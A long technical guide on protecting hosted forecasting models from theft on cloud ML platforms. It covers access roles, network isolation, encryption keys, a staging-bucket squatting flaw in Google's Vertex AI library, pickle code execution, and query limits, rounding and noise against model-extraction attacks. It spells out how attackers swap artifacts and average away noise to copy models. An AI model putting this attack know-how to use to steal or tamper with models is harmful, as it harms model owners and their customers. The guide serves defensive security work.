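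AWS's sample replacement policy for training jobs allows fewer kinds of action than the policy it replaces, but its `Resource` line is an asterisk, so the role can read and write files in every bucket in the account. An owner who copied it would give a training job wider access to stored files than the original policy did. AWS follows it with a version that names particular buckets and paths, which is the one to copy.

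AWS also offers a sample policy for teams that use one role for their notebook, training jobs and hosted models. This policy is even riskier for hosting because it allows every SageMaker action, access to files in every bucket, and passing any role to SageMaker. An intruder who exploited a flaw in a forecasting container could then do nearly everything that the data scientists can.

Vertex AI's documented default permissions are narrower for endpoints than for training. Google Cloud states that the default prediction account can read the model's artifact and that customers cannot change the account's permissions. A custom account's permissions replace these, so an overly broad account, such as one that can edit the whole project, would make the endpoint less secure than the default.

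With Azure's default, it is worth checking what else is in the workspace's storage account, because an identity that can read the account can also read any training data and other models the team keeps there.

### One identity for training and one for each model

Since a hosted model needs only read access to its artifact, the electricity company should create one role for training and five for hosting, one per model. On SageMaker, the storage part of customer 1's hosting role would be:

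```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-forecasts/c1/model.tar.gz"
}
```

The role also needs permission to fetch the container image and write logs, but not to list the bucket, write artifacts or call endpoints. If each release has a new file name, someone must update the policy every time. The company could instead let the role read everything under `c1/`, which is simpler but also lets the container read customer 1's old models.

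On Vertex AI, the owner attaches a custom service account when deploying the model. Changing the roles of Google's service agents does not restrict the prediction container, because the container does not run under them. Google Cloud allows up to 20 custom accounts per project, region and service. That is enough for five models, but a company with hundreds of customers would need to share accounts between models or spread the models over several projects.

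Even when an owner configures a custom account on Vertex AI, Google still uses its default account to fetch container images, and batch jobs still read and write storage and BigQuery through the service agent. An owner who wants strict separation should therefore run batch forecasts in a project that contains only the data needed for those forecasts.

### Who may assign an identity

Narrow roles achieve little if anyone who deploys a model can give it a powerful role. On AWS, the `iam:PassRole` permission controls which roles an engineer can assign. A trust policy defines who may use a role, but every SageMaker execution role has the same one, which names the SageMaker service. The trust policy therefore doesn't stop an engineer from giving the training role to an endpoint.

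The owner has to set the limit in the engineer's policy. AWS's sample policies allow `iam:PassRole` on every role as long as the recipient is SageMaker, so an engineer can still pass the most powerful SageMaker role in the account. The electricity company should instead list the permitted roles by name, allowing data scientists to pass only the training role and the operations team to pass only the five hosting roles. The hosting roles themselves should not include `iam:PassRole`.

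Google's equivalent permission is `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, and the owner should grant it on individual service accounts rather than on a whole project. Google Cloud's `enable_custom_service_account` setting makes every workload on a resource use a customer-managed account instead of the default account for training code. Where the setting is available, it prevents workloads from running under the default account when an engineer forgets to name one.

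Unit 42 recommends giving very few people permission to deploy models in a project that contains sensitive models. This restriction is needed even when the hosting account has a narrow role, because the container can still copy its own model artifact.

### Blocking outbound connections

A thief who gets code into a container usually needs a network connection to send anything out, and SageMaker's containers have internet access by default. Cloudaware's *SageMaker models should have network isolation enabled* reproduces an AWS security check that fails any hosted model without network isolation.

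The owner turns on network isolation by setting `EnableNetworkIsolation` to true when defining the model. According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*, the container then cannot make outbound calls to any service, including S3, and receives no AWS credentials. SageMaker still uses the hosting role to download the artifact, but AWS says this happens outside the container. Code inside the container can read the local copy of the model but cannot use the hosting role.

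For a forecaster that needs only its input and its parameters, isolation gives more protection than a narrow role alone, but it breaks models that fetch data during a request. If the electricity container looks up the temperature, the company would have to move the lookup to its gateway and include the temperature in the request. Some of AWS's own managed containers do not support isolation, so the owner should check before choosing one. Logging still works because, according to AWS, processes outside the container send the logs.

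The company should still keep the role narrow, since one wrong setting in the next release could remove the isolation. An isolated container can also leak information through its answers. A malicious model could encode its parameters in the last digits of its forecasts for a caller who knows how to decode them. Rounding the forecasts at the gateway would slow this leak.

On any platform, the owner should test the restrictions by deploying a harmless container under the real hosting identity. The container can try to connect to an outside address, request credentials, list the storage buckets and read another customer's model. Each attempt should fail, except that a container without isolation may obtain credentials that give access only to its own artifact.

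### Separate projects for valuable models

Permissions within a single Google Cloud project do little to separate teams. According to Google Cloud, owners can control access to most Vertex AI resources only at the level of a project, folder or organisation. If one user registers a model, every other authorised user in the project can access, change or delete it. Each project also has its own default service agents, some of which can read all the data stored in it.

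The electricity company should put its five production models in one project and the meter readings, experiments and training jobs in another. That way, a compromised endpoint is not in the same project as the training data, and a data scientist testing a downloaded model does not run it in the same project as the production models. If one model is worth far more than the rest, it should have its own project. On AWS, a separate account serves the same purpose.

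To release a model, the company can copy it from the training project to the production project. Google Cloud lets the owner name a custom account for the copy. The account must belong to the production project, and the person making the copy needs `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` on it. Where the platform allows, giving the account read access to only the approved model limits what the production project can reach in the training project. A team can easily undo this separation by granting a production service agent access to the training bucket because a job failed without it.

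### One compromised container at the electricity company

Suppose an intruder exploits a software flaw in the `forecast-c1` container on SageMaker. The company stores its five models and two years of hourly readings from 10,000 meters, about 175 million values, in a bucket with "sagemaker" in its name. The table compares the default policy with the narrow role.

| Target | Broad role | Narrow role |
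|---|---|---|
| Customer 1's model | Copy, replace or delete | Copy |
| The other four models | Copy, replace or delete | No access |
| 175 million stored readings | Copy, alter or delete | No access |
| File names in the company's other buckets | Read | No access |
| Forecasts from the other four endpoints | Request | No access |
| Customer 1's incoming requests | Read | Read |

The narrow role cannot protect the incoming requests, because the container has to read them to make forecasts. With 2,000 windows of 168 readings each, the intruder collects 336,000 readings on the first night and 48,000 new ones each later night. Network isolation helps because it leaves the intruder no direct connection for sending the readings out. It also makes customer 1's model much harder to take out of the container, although the file is already there.

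Separating the projects without narrowing the role would protect the stored readings but not the other four models, which are also in production. Both measures take little work for five models, and neither changes customers' forecasts.

### What the customer cannot inspect

A customer can review its own policies but not the provider's side of the service. ModeLeak's second flaw was in a tenant project, where Google kept copies of the customer's container images and model files. Even with access to that project, the Unit 42 researchers could not list their account's permissions and had to find them by testing. A customer that checked every role in its own project would have found nothing wrong, and customers have no direct way to confirm that the fix works.

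A custom hosting account might have limited the damage from that flaw, but this is uncertain because Google still uses a default account to fetch images. Separate projects would probably have limited it more reliably, because each tenant project serves one customer project and the researchers describe copying models only from their own project. Giving the most valuable model its own project therefore also reduces the damage from mistakes that only the provider can see. An owner who cannot accept the remaining risk has to host the model on servers it controls and secure them itself.

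## Storing and encrypting the model files

Narrow roles and separate projects protect a model's production copy. But a thief needs only one copy, and by the time a model goes live, several others usually exist, often in places with looser permissions.

### An inventory of copies

The owner should list every copy before choosing encryption keys, because most encryption settings cover only one storage location.

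| Copy | How it arises | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training output | Each training job writes an archive | Archives from old and failed experiments |
| Registry | The team registers a version for release | Old versions that nobody uses |
| Staging storage | A software library uploads the files before registering them | Who owns the bucket |
| Container image | An engineer builds the model into the image | Who can download the image |
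| Server disk | The service copies the artifact to each server | Which key encrypts the disk |
| Core dump | SageMaker saves a crashed container's memory to S3, if the owner has enabled this | Who can read the destination |
| Notebook | A data scientist loads the model to examine it | Snapshots and shared folders |
| Backups and exports | Staff copy files to other accounts or laptops | Whether anyone still needs them |

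If the electricity company releases each of its five models monthly and keeps every archive in both its training account and its production account, it adds 120 archives a year, only five of which serve customers at any time. Last month's model probably forecasts almost as well as the current one, so it would still be worth stealing.

Model copies saved in notebooks are easy to forget. When someone stops a SageMaker notebook, the service takes a snapshot of its storage volume and keeps it until someone deletes the notebook, according to AWS's *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints*. AWS's *Data protection* states that in SageMaker Studio, Amazon's browser-based workspace, the shared file volume remains even after the owner deletes the workspace's domain, so a model that a data scientist saved there can outlast the project that produced it.

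### How envelope encryption works

Cloud storage services encrypt files in two layers. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key, which stays in the provider's key service, encrypts the data key. If $a$ is the artifact, $d$ the data key and $K$ the master key, the storage service keeps

$$c=E_d(a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad w=E_K(d)$$

On S3, AWS describes the steps for an upload as follows:

1. S3 asks the key service, AWS KMS, for a new data key.
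2. KMS creates $d$, encrypts it under $K$, and returns both $d$ and $w$.
3. S3 encrypts the file with $d$ and then removes $d$ from memory.
4. S3 stores $w$ alongside the encrypted file.

When someone downloads the file, S3 sends $w$ to KMS, which decrypts it and returns $d$. S3 then decrypts the file, sends it to the reader and removes $d$ from memory. KMS handles only the short data key, however large the model is. Someone who steals the disk has $c$ and $w$ but cannot decrypt either without $K$.

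### Where a customer-managed key adds a second check

S3 has encrypted every new file since January 5, 2023, but by default it uses keys that S3 manages. Readers need no permission for those keys, so the default encryption does not stop anyone with read access to a model file from getting it decrypted.

AWS also offers a ready-made KMS key called `aws/s3`. According to an answer on AWS's help site, its policy lets any principal in the account use the key through S3. The customer cannot tighten this policy, so the key adds no real check on colleagues or compromised programs in the same account.

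A customer-managed key adds a second permission check. S3 uses the key on behalf of the principal that requested the file, so a data scientist with `s3:GetObject` but not `kms:Decrypt` cannot download the model. If the key's own policy is narrow, an overly broad storage policy does not expose the unencrypted files.

AWS's *Default key policy* explains that the default lets the account's ordinary access policies grant any operation on the key. A role that can read the stored model files and has `kms:*` on every resource could therefore decrypt them. The electricity company can instead let ordinary policies grant only administrative operations, and use the key policy to name the roles that may decrypt. Anyone who can edit the key policy can still add their own role, so that permission should belong to someone who doesn't manage the storage.

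S3 requires the caller to have permission both to read the file and to use its encryption key, but Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage require only permission to read the file. Google Cloud explains that the project's storage service agent decrypts the file for anyone who may read it. Microsoft describes a similar process, in which the storage account decrypts the file using its own managed identity. On both platforms, the owner can cut off everyone at once by disabling a customer-managed key, but an enabled key does not stop someone who has storage access without key access.

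Owners on Google Cloud and Azure must therefore rely on storage permissions. Azure storage accounts also have account keys, which work like shared passwords for the stored data. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* explains how to turn them off, after which callers must prove their identity through Entra. Programs that still use an account key will then fail immediately, so the owner should try the change on a test workspace first. For archive copies that no endpoint loads, the owner can encrypt the file before uploading it and keep the key elsewhere, which restores the second check on any platform.

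### Who needs permission to decrypt

On SageMaker, the owner can work out the necessary key permissions by following the artifact from training to hosting.

| Moment | Principal | Permission on the key |
|---|---|---|
| Save the artifact after training | Training role | `kms:GenerateDataKey`, and `kms:Decrypt` if the upload is in several parts |
| Start the endpoint | Hosting role | `kms:Decrypt` |
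| Add or replace a server | Hosting role | `kms:Decrypt` again |
| Deploy a release | Operations team | None |
| Request a forecast | Customer's program | None |

A new server presumably starts without the model on its disk, so the hosting role needs its decryption permission for as long as the endpoint runs. An engineer who removes the permission after a successful deployment may see no problem until the endpoint next adds a server.

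A customer-managed key on the server's disk requires a further permission, `kms:CreateGrant`, which lets a role pass on use of the key. AWS requires it for training jobs with such disks, and AWS's *volumeKmsKeyId* requires it for the endpoints that SageMaker creates when it tests different server types. Since this permission is more powerful than decryption alone, the electricity company should use one key for its artifacts and another for its disks. The artifact key's policy for customer 1's hosting role would then contain:

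```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/host-c1" },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "kms:ViaService": "s3.eu-west-1.amazonaws.com" }
  }
}
```

The asterisk is harmless here because, in a key policy, it means only the key the policy is attached to. The condition lets the role decrypt only files it requests through S3. With a separate artifact key for each of the five models, `host-c1` could not decrypt the other four archives even if a mistake in the storage policy let it read them.

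If the company trains models in one AWS account and hosts them in another, it needs a customer-managed key because other accounts cannot use `aws/s3`. AWS's sample policy for this arrangement also allows the deploying role to encrypt and re-encrypt files. A role that only loads a model does not need those permissions.

Ready-made policies can also widen access to keys. In June 2024, AWS added decryption to its full-access policy for the model registry. This permission covers keys tagged `sagemaker=true` when used through SageMaker, so adding that tag to an artifact key can let everyone with the policy decrypt with it.

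On Vertex AI, the owner gives Google's service agents permission to use the key, and staff need no permission to decrypt. Google Cloud's *CMEK* recommends keeping keys in a separate project from the models. This prevents a model administrator from also controlling the keys.

On Azure, the storage account's identity needs permission to encrypt and decrypt data keys. The model artifact's key should be stored outside the key vault attached to the Azure Machine Learning workspace, because Microsoft notes that the workspace's identity can access every key and password in that vault.

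### Server disks and other exceptions

Encrypting the stored artifact does not settle how the service encrypts the copy on the server.

| | SageMaker AI | Vertex AI | Azure Machine Learning, managed endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for the model on the server | A temporary key, which SageMaker discards after encrypting the volume | A Google-managed key | A Microsoft-managed key on the system disk |
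| Customer-managed key | Available for the model's storage volume | Available for deployed model files | Not available |
| Main exception | Server types with local storage | Data in memory | The temporary disk may have no encryption |

SageMaker's temporary key protects the data on a stolen disk well, since nobody keeps a copy of the key. A customer-managed key mainly adds control over how the key is used. AWS's *sagemaker-endpoint-config-kms-key-required* describes an automatic check that flags any endpoint configuration without one.

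That check can give false reassurance because a hardware module encrypts the local disks on some SageMaker servers. AWS's *CreateEndpointConfig* says that the customer's key does not encrypt these disks, whereas AWS's guide to endpoint encryption says that customers cannot use a key with these servers at all. If SageMaker accepts a key for such a server, the endpoint will pass the check even though the key does not cover the local disk. An owner who must use its own key everywhere needs a server type without local storage.

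The endpoint's disk key does not cover files that the endpoint sends to S3. Core dumps and data capture each have their own key setting. A core dump can include the model's parameters because the container had them in memory when it crashed.

On Vertex AI, a model's encryption key does not automatically apply to the storage buckets the team uses with it. Google encrypts file and job names with its own keys, and someone with storage permission can still list or delete files after the owner disables the customer-managed key. The electricity company should therefore keep customers' names out of file names.

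Azure encrypts the temporary disk on its managed servers only if the owner created the workspace with the `hbi_workspace` setting. Owners cannot change this setting later. If the owner's subscription has already had compute clusters, the owner has to ask Microsoft support to turn on this encryption, even in a new workspace.

Microsoft recommends its Kubernetes service for "production-grade encryption" of deployed models, and customers can encrypt its disks with their own keys. But Azure Machine Learning endpoints on Kubernetes cannot use Entra tokens, so the owner would lose the best way to tell callers apart. For the electricity company, a stolen caller credential is more likely than a stolen Microsoft disk, so the managed endpoint is probably the better choice.

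### What encryption stops

Encryption at rest protects against someone who obtains a disk or a raw copy of the stored data. On S3, a customer-managed key also protects against a principal that has access to the storage but not to the key. This second protection matters more to most owners, because they set the permissions and can get them wrong, whereas the provider controls physical access to its disks.

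TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts data in transit over the network. S3 rejects requests for KMS-encrypted files unless they use TLS, and Azure Machine Learning uses it for storage access and calls to its endpoints. This prevents an eavesdropper from collecting meter readings and forecasts to train a substitute model. If customers call through the company's gateway, TLS has to cover both the connection to the gateway and the connection from the gateway to the endpoint.

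Encrypting the model files does not prevent model extraction, or theft by someone using a stolen identity that has permission to both read and decrypt the files. It also does not stop malicious code in a running container, because the container needs the model in usable form.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary servers keep a model unencrypted in memory while it runs. Confidential computing uses processors that encrypt a program's memory and decrypt it only inside the chip. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software is running, a process called attestation. The owner's key service can check this statement and release the model's decryption key only to approved software.

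Managed endpoints offer little encryption of data in memory. AWS's `CreateEndpointConfig` operation has settings for disk encryption and network isolation but none for encrypted memory. On Google's endpoints, customer-managed keys don't protect data in memory, and Microsoft's encryption options for Azure Machine Learning servers cover disks. Unless the provider confirms that an endpoint uses confidential hardware, the owner should assume that the model is readable in the server's memory.

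All three providers sell confidential virtual machines. Running the forecaster on one would reduce the need to trust the provider's staff and the software that manages the physical machine. A malicious library inside the approved container could still read the decrypted parameters, because it has the same access to them as the forecaster. The electricity company would have to maintain its own server and would still face its most likely threats, so confidential computing makes sense only if a contract or law requires protection from the cloud provider.

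### The Vertex AI storage-name flaw

An attacker can also steal a model before the customer's encryption settings apply. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, published in June 2026, describes a flaw in `google-cloud-aiplatform`, Google's Python library for Vertex AI. The flaw let an outsider receive and replace a customer's model without access to the customer's project.

When a user uploads a model from a local folder, the library first copies the files to a staging bucket. If the user did not name a bucket, the library built a name from the project's ID and the region, such as `my-project-vertex-staging-us-central1`. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project ID could create that bucket first. The library checked whether the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it would upload the model to the attacker's bucket.

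The researchers demonstrated the swap with a small program that ran automatically whenever a file arrived:

1. The victim's library uploads a model file of 601 bytes.
2. After 0.8 seconds, the attacker's program detects it.
3. After 1.4 seconds, the program has replaced it with a malicious file of 2,945 bytes.
4. After 2.5 seconds, Google's service agent reads the replacement.

The attacker had about a second to spare, but stealing the model did not depend on timing because the original file had already arrived in the attacker's bucket. The owner's customer-managed keys would not have protected that copy, since the attacker controlled the bucket's settings.

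When the victim deployed the model, the malicious file ran the attacker's code and sent out the container's credentials. The researchers used these credentials to read model files from other deployments in the same tenant project, as they had in ModeLeak, and could also list the names of all the BigQuery tables in the victim's own project. The two fixes that Unit 42 describes stop the upload from going to the wrong location but do not reduce what the credentials can access.

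The attack worked only if the default bucket did not yet exist in that region and the user had not chosen another bucket. A team was therefore most exposed during its first upload in a new project or region. Unit 42 tested the attack in its own environment and does not report any real thefts.

Unit 42 found the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. Google added a random component to the bucket name in version 1.144.0 on March 31, 2026, and an ownership check in version 1.148.0 on April 15. Owners should treat the versions between 1.140.0 and 1.144.0 as unsafe too, since they came before the first fix. People and automated release jobs that upload models need version 1.148.0 or later. The automated jobs often stay on an old version until someone changes it.

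### Controlling uploads and checking artifacts

The simplest safeguard is for the owner to create the staging bucket and name it in every upload. Unit 42 recommends setting the `staging_bucket` parameter even with the fixed version of the library. On Google Cloud, the release script can check that the bucket belongs to the company's project before uploading anything. On S3, a request can include the expected owner's account number, and S3 refuses the request if the bucket belongs to someone else.

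A digital signature lets the container detect a swapped artifact. The release manager computes a hash of the approved artifact $a$ and signs it with a private key:

$$s=\mathrm{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},\ \mathrm{SHA256}(a)\big)$$

The container hashes the file it has received and checks $s$ with the matching public key. If even one byte has changed, the check fails and the container should refuse to load the model. Encryption does not detect such changes, because a thief who can write to the bucket can upload a malicious file, which the storage service will encrypt as usual.

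The signature check has to happen after the file's last move and before the container loads it. A check before the upload would have missed Unit 42's attack, because the attacker swapped the file later. The public key should be in the container image, where someone who can write to the artifact bucket cannot replace it. A provider's ready-made container may load the file without checking any signature, so the owner may need to build its own. Signing also does not guarantee that the approved model is harmless, because if a poisoned library altered the model during training, the release manager would sign the altered version.

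The damage an attacker can do by replacing a model file depends on the file's format. Python programs often save models with pickle, a format for storing program objects, or with joblib, which builds on it. A pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can use these to run any Python code. The code runs as the program loads the file, so checking the model after loading it can't prevent the attack.

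Safer formats store only data and provide no way to run code. The safetensors format holds arrays of numbers and a short description of each, which is enough for the parameters of a neural forecaster. Some libraries for tree-based models can save them as JSON or plain text. A flaw in the program that reads such a file could still cause harm.

Changing the parameter format achieves little if the same archive contains Python scripts that the container runs. The electricity company should put its code in the container image and only parameters in the artifact. Some forecasting libraries make this difficult. For example, AutoGluon saves its predictors with pickle, so an owner who uses it has to rely on signatures, a narrow hosting role and network isolation.

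### Testing storage and keys

The owner should test the controls with a harmless model and roles created for the purpose.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Download the artifact with storage permission but no key permission | S3 refuses; Google Cloud and Azure allow it |
| Download it with key permission but no storage permission | Every platform refuses |
| Upload an artifact without naming the required key | The service refuses, or applies the intended key by default |
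| Upload to a bucket with the expected name in another test account | The release script stops before sending the file |
| Change one byte of a signed artifact and deploy it | The container refuses to load it |

For the first test on S3, the tester should confirm that the error is about the key, then add `kms:Decrypt` and check that the download succeeds. In a walkthrough on the AWS security blog, programs that use a role lose access to the data in the bucket when the role is removed from the key policy. If the download succeeds without key permission, the file may still be encrypted with an S3-managed key. Changing a bucket's default key does not re-encrypt the files already in it, so the owner should check each old archive.

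### What happens when a key stops working

Disabling or deleting an encryption key can take the owner's own forecasts offline. On Vertex AI, Google automatically undeploys the model when its key is disabled. On Azure, disabling a storage account's key blocks every user from reading the files in that account, which may include all five models and their training data. Microsoft says the change usually takes effect in about an hour. An Azure endpoint that has already loaded the model may keep running longer, but it could fail when it restarts.

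On AWS, making a KMS key unusable by mistake can cause a failure long afterwards. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The server already has the data key, so the disk keeps working after the KMS key becomes unusable. But if someone detaches the disk, attempts to attach it again will fail.

A SageMaker endpoint would probably behave similarly. If someone at the electricity company disabled an artifact key on a Monday, that night's forecasts might run normally, and the endpoint might fail only weeks later when SageMaker replaced a server. The engineer on duty would then have little reason to suspect the key. The company can check this by disabling the key for a test copy of the endpoint and then adding a server.

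Re-enabling a disabled key makes the files readable again, but deleting a key is permanent once any waiting or recovery period ends. Azure requires a recovery period for deleted keys that protect storage, and AWS requires a waiting period before deletion. Once the key is gone, every backup encrypted under it is also unreadable, so the company should keep one recovery copy of each production model under a different key and add that copy to the inventory. Google Cloud advises owners to find every file that depends on a key version and re-encrypt it before disabling or destroying that version.

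## Limiting queries and the detail of forecasts

When a customer copies a model through permitted calls, the owner can only make the copying slower or less exact, by limiting how many forecasts the customer receives, how precise they are, or which inputs the customer may choose. Most of these limits also make the service less useful to honest customers.

### Query budgets

A thief needs only 169 well-chosen queries to copy a linear version of the electricity model, and each customer makes 2,000 queries a night. A limit based on normal traffic therefore cannot prevent copying, because it would have to hold each customer below 169 queries for the whole life of the model, about 8% of one night's ordinary use.

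A query budget helps when copying a model takes far more queries than a customer normally makes. Suppose the extraction audit shows that a substitute for a neural forecaster needs 500,000 forecasts to gain half of the original's advantage. At 0.3 to 1 second per forecast, an unrestricted caller could collect them in two to six days. A budget of 2,200 forecasts a night, which leaves 10% for repeated calls after errors, would increase this to 227 nights without honest customers noticing the limit.

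Attacks that recover a network's parameters can take even longer. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja needed 7.7 million queries to copy a small network with 80 inputs from finely rounded outputs. At 2,200 queries a night, that would take more than nine years.

An access policy allows or refuses each call without counting earlier ones, so the gateway has to keep the count. Amazon's API Gateway has built-in quotas for each customer's key, but AWS's *Usage plans and API keys for REST APIs in API Gateway* warns that they are "not hard limits" and that owners should not rely on them to block access. The quotas also count requests, not forecasts, and one request can cover many meters. The company's own gateway program should therefore deduct the number of forecasts from a stored balance before it calls the model.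 It has to check the balance and deduct from it in a single step, or a caller who sends many requests at once could use the same balance several times.

Researchers have also proposed making each query require more computation. *Let Them Steal* (2026) mentions a 2022 scheme that does this without changing the answers. In the electricity case, a thief who stays within the contract would need no more computation than an honest customer.

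### Shared accounts and budgets per meter

A query limit per account fails if the thief has many accounts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that people trying to copy its Claude models made more than 16 million calls from about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 calls per account. Five electricity customers who divided the linear attack between them would need only 34 queries each.

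The electricity company can set its budget by meter instead, for example one forecast per registered meter per night. A second account then brings no extra forecasts, because each meter belongs to one customer. The company has to check new meters against the grid operator's records, or a customer could register meters that don't exist. Customers with genuine meters can still pool their forecasts, up to 10,000 a night if all five take part.

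A limit on queries per meter restricts the caller's choice of inputs only if the company takes the readings from its own records. If the caller supplies the readings, a thief could send any 168 numbers under a real meter's name and still get 2,000 chosen queries a night.

### Rounding and input checks

Rounding the forecasts looks like a cheap way to hide the model's exact coefficients. If the company rounds to a step of $s$, each answer is off by at most $s/2$. A thief who probes a linear model one input at a time can use a value of $K$ instead of 1 and divide the change in the answer by $K$. The error in the estimate $\hat w$ of a coefficient $w$ is then at most

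$$|\hat w-w|\le\frac{s/2+s/2}{K}=\frac{s}{K}$$

With forecasts rounded to 1 kWh, the error in each coefficient is at most 0.001 for $K=1{,}000$ and 0.02 for $K=50$. For a household that uses 1 kWh every hour, the errors in all 168 coefficients could add up to 0.17 kWh in the first case and 3.4 kWh in the second, although in practice they would partly cancel.

Rounding therefore gives little protection unless the company also rejects implausible inputs. A 100-ampere household connection at 230 volts can carry at most 23 kWh in an hour, so an hourly reading of 1,000 kWh is false. The limit on readings must depend on the type of meter, because a single limit high enough for factories would let the thief use $K=1{,}000$ on any meter. A limit based on each household's past use would be tighter, but could reject genuine readings after someone buys an electric car.

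Per-window normalisation makes the input check even more important. In a normalised linear model, multiplying every reading by 1,000 also multiplies the forecast by 1,000, but the rounding step stays the same. A thief can then divide the result by 1,000 to recover the forecast for the original window to within 0.0005 kWh.

Even with both measures, a linear model is not safe. If forecasts range over several kWh, the rounding errors on different windows behave much like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 kWh. By fitting the coefficients to at least 16,900 real windows, at least nine nights' worth for one customer, the thief could reduce the effect of these errors on the copy's forecasts to about 0.03 kWh.

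Rounding forecasts to the nearest 1 kWh would raise a typical error for honest customers from 0.40 kWh to about 0.49 kWh. It can also bias totals. If 2,000 households each have a forecast of 0.4 kWh, the rounded forecasts add up to zero instead of 800 kWh. Rounding to 0.01 kWh doesn't harm customers, but at $K=50$ an attacker can still estimate each coefficient with an error of at most 0.0002.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on neural networks, which estimate slopes from pairs of nearby inputs. Noman and colleagues first tested a 2020 attack that uses tiny input changes. It failed in all nine runs when rounding altered the outputs by about one part in ten billion. They then widened the gap between inputs as far as possible while staying in a region where the network is linear. This lowers the maximum slope error, which is the rounding step divided by the gap. The new attack succeeded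 in all six runs at the same rounding level.

Coarser rounding, with an output error of about five parts per million, stopped five of the six runs on networks with one hidden layer. Noman and colleagues conclude that sufficiently coarse rounding works. But their single run on a network with two hidden layers produced a copy with about 11% error even when rounding changed the outputs by roughly one part in a thousand. An owner cannot use results from these small networks to choose a safe level of rounding.

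*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for one component of a transformer. Rounding outputs to four decimal places cut the average match between recovered and true weight directions from 0.92 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. Making the input changes 30 times larger restored it to 0.92. The attacker queried the component directly, which a caller of a forecasting endpoint normally cannot do. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that limiting output precision alone does not generally prevent extraction.

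### Why random noise averages away

Suppose the company adds random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every forecast, drawn afresh each time. If a thief sends the same window $n$ times, the variances of the noise add up to $n\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average divides the variance by $n^2$, so the remaining error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

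If the service adds noise of 0.2 kWh to its forecasts, an attacker can reduce the error to 0.02 kWh by averaging 100 repeats of each query. Repeating all 169 queries 100 times takes 16,900 calls, or nine nights. The noise also raises every honest customer's typical error from 0.40 to 0.45 kWh.

The company can stop the thief from averaging out the noise over identical queries by fixing the noise for each input. The gateway computes a hash of the window with a secret key and uses the result to generate the noise, so the same window always gets the same answer. The key must stay secret, or the thief could compute the noise and subtract it.

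A thief can get around this by changing one reading by 0.001 kWh, which produces new noise but barely affects the true forecast. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a 2022 attack that averages the answers to several slightly altered versions of an input. The gateway could round the readings in each window before hashing it, but the thief could then make slightly larger changes.

A thief can copy a linear model without using near-duplicate windows. Fitting 169 coefficients to 16,900 different windows averages the noise across them and leaves an error of about 0.02 kWh in the copy's forecasts, the same as in the repeated attack. Fixed noise does not protect against this, because the thief never repeats a window.

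### The query-flooding papers of 2020

In 2020, some services used differential privacy to protect their answers, adding noise to each answer instead of during training. A privacy budget $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the noise. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) named the averaging attack, described it on linear and logistic regression, and proposed noise that varied from query to query. Its author withdrew it within months, reporting "a serious mistake", so its results are not evidence that the defence works.

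A second paper, *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020), describes an attack that adapts the number of repeated queries to the noise. For a model with $n$ inputs, the attacker needs $n+1$ queries to solve the equations, sends each one several times and averages the answers. If the averages are still too uncertain, the attacker doubles the number of repeats.

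Yan and colleagues tested the attack only on classifiers, using logistic regression and small neural networks. On a spam filter with 46 inputs, the copy agreed with the original on about 70% of test records after 17 repeats (799 queries) and 90% after 36 (1,692 queries). Both totals are within one electricity customer's nightly allowance. Neither rounding the scores to two decimals nor an earlier defence with a fixed privacy budget made much difference.

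Yan and colleagues' own defence estimates how much a caller has learned by comparing the queries with the training data, then adds more noise as the estimate grows. It held the copies' accuracy to between 50% and 60%. They acknowledge that it mainly slows the attack, and they leave collusion to later work. The defence would work poorly for the electricity company, because an honest customer with 2,000 varied windows a night would appear to learn a lot and would soon receive worse forecasts.

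### Caliber's controlled noise

Later work uses noise to make copying a model harder rather than impossible. Caliber, a method by Wang and colleagues, adds noise only for accounts that the provider already suspects. It adds the noise to logits, the raw scores that a classifier gives each possible class. The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspect should keep, such as 75% of the normal level, and Caliber calculates the noise needed.

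The method measures the gap between the two highest scores on each of a set of test inputs and takes the median. Noise that is small compared with this gap rarely changes the winning class. When Wang and colleagues divided the noise by the gap, they found that accuracy fell along a similar curve for many kinds of model. By fitting a curve to each model, they reached their accuracy targets with an average relative error of about 1%.

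They then trained copies of an image classifier that was 64.0% accurate. Copies trained on its clean answers were 59.7% to 61.0% accurate. When noise cut the original's accuracy to 47.2%, the copies reached 49.3% to 51.5%, higher than the noisy answers they were trained on. Training on many different images had averaged out roughly 40% of the lost accuracy.

In a separate run, 16 repeats of each query with fresh noise brought the copy back to 60.4%, almost the same as with no defence. When the noise was fixed for each input, 16 repeats left the copy at 50.3%. The method therefore forced the thief to pay for about 16 times as many queries or find near-duplicate images. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the repeats needed to recover the clean scores for one input, but note that the bound does not limit copying across many inputs.

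These results do not carry over directly to forecasts. A forecast has no winning class, so the noise cannot be set by the gap between the top scores. Mild noise does not affect a customer who reads only a classifier's chosen label, but any noise makes a forecast less accurate. Wang and colleagues tested image classifiers and language models answering multiple-choice questions, but no models with continuous outputs.

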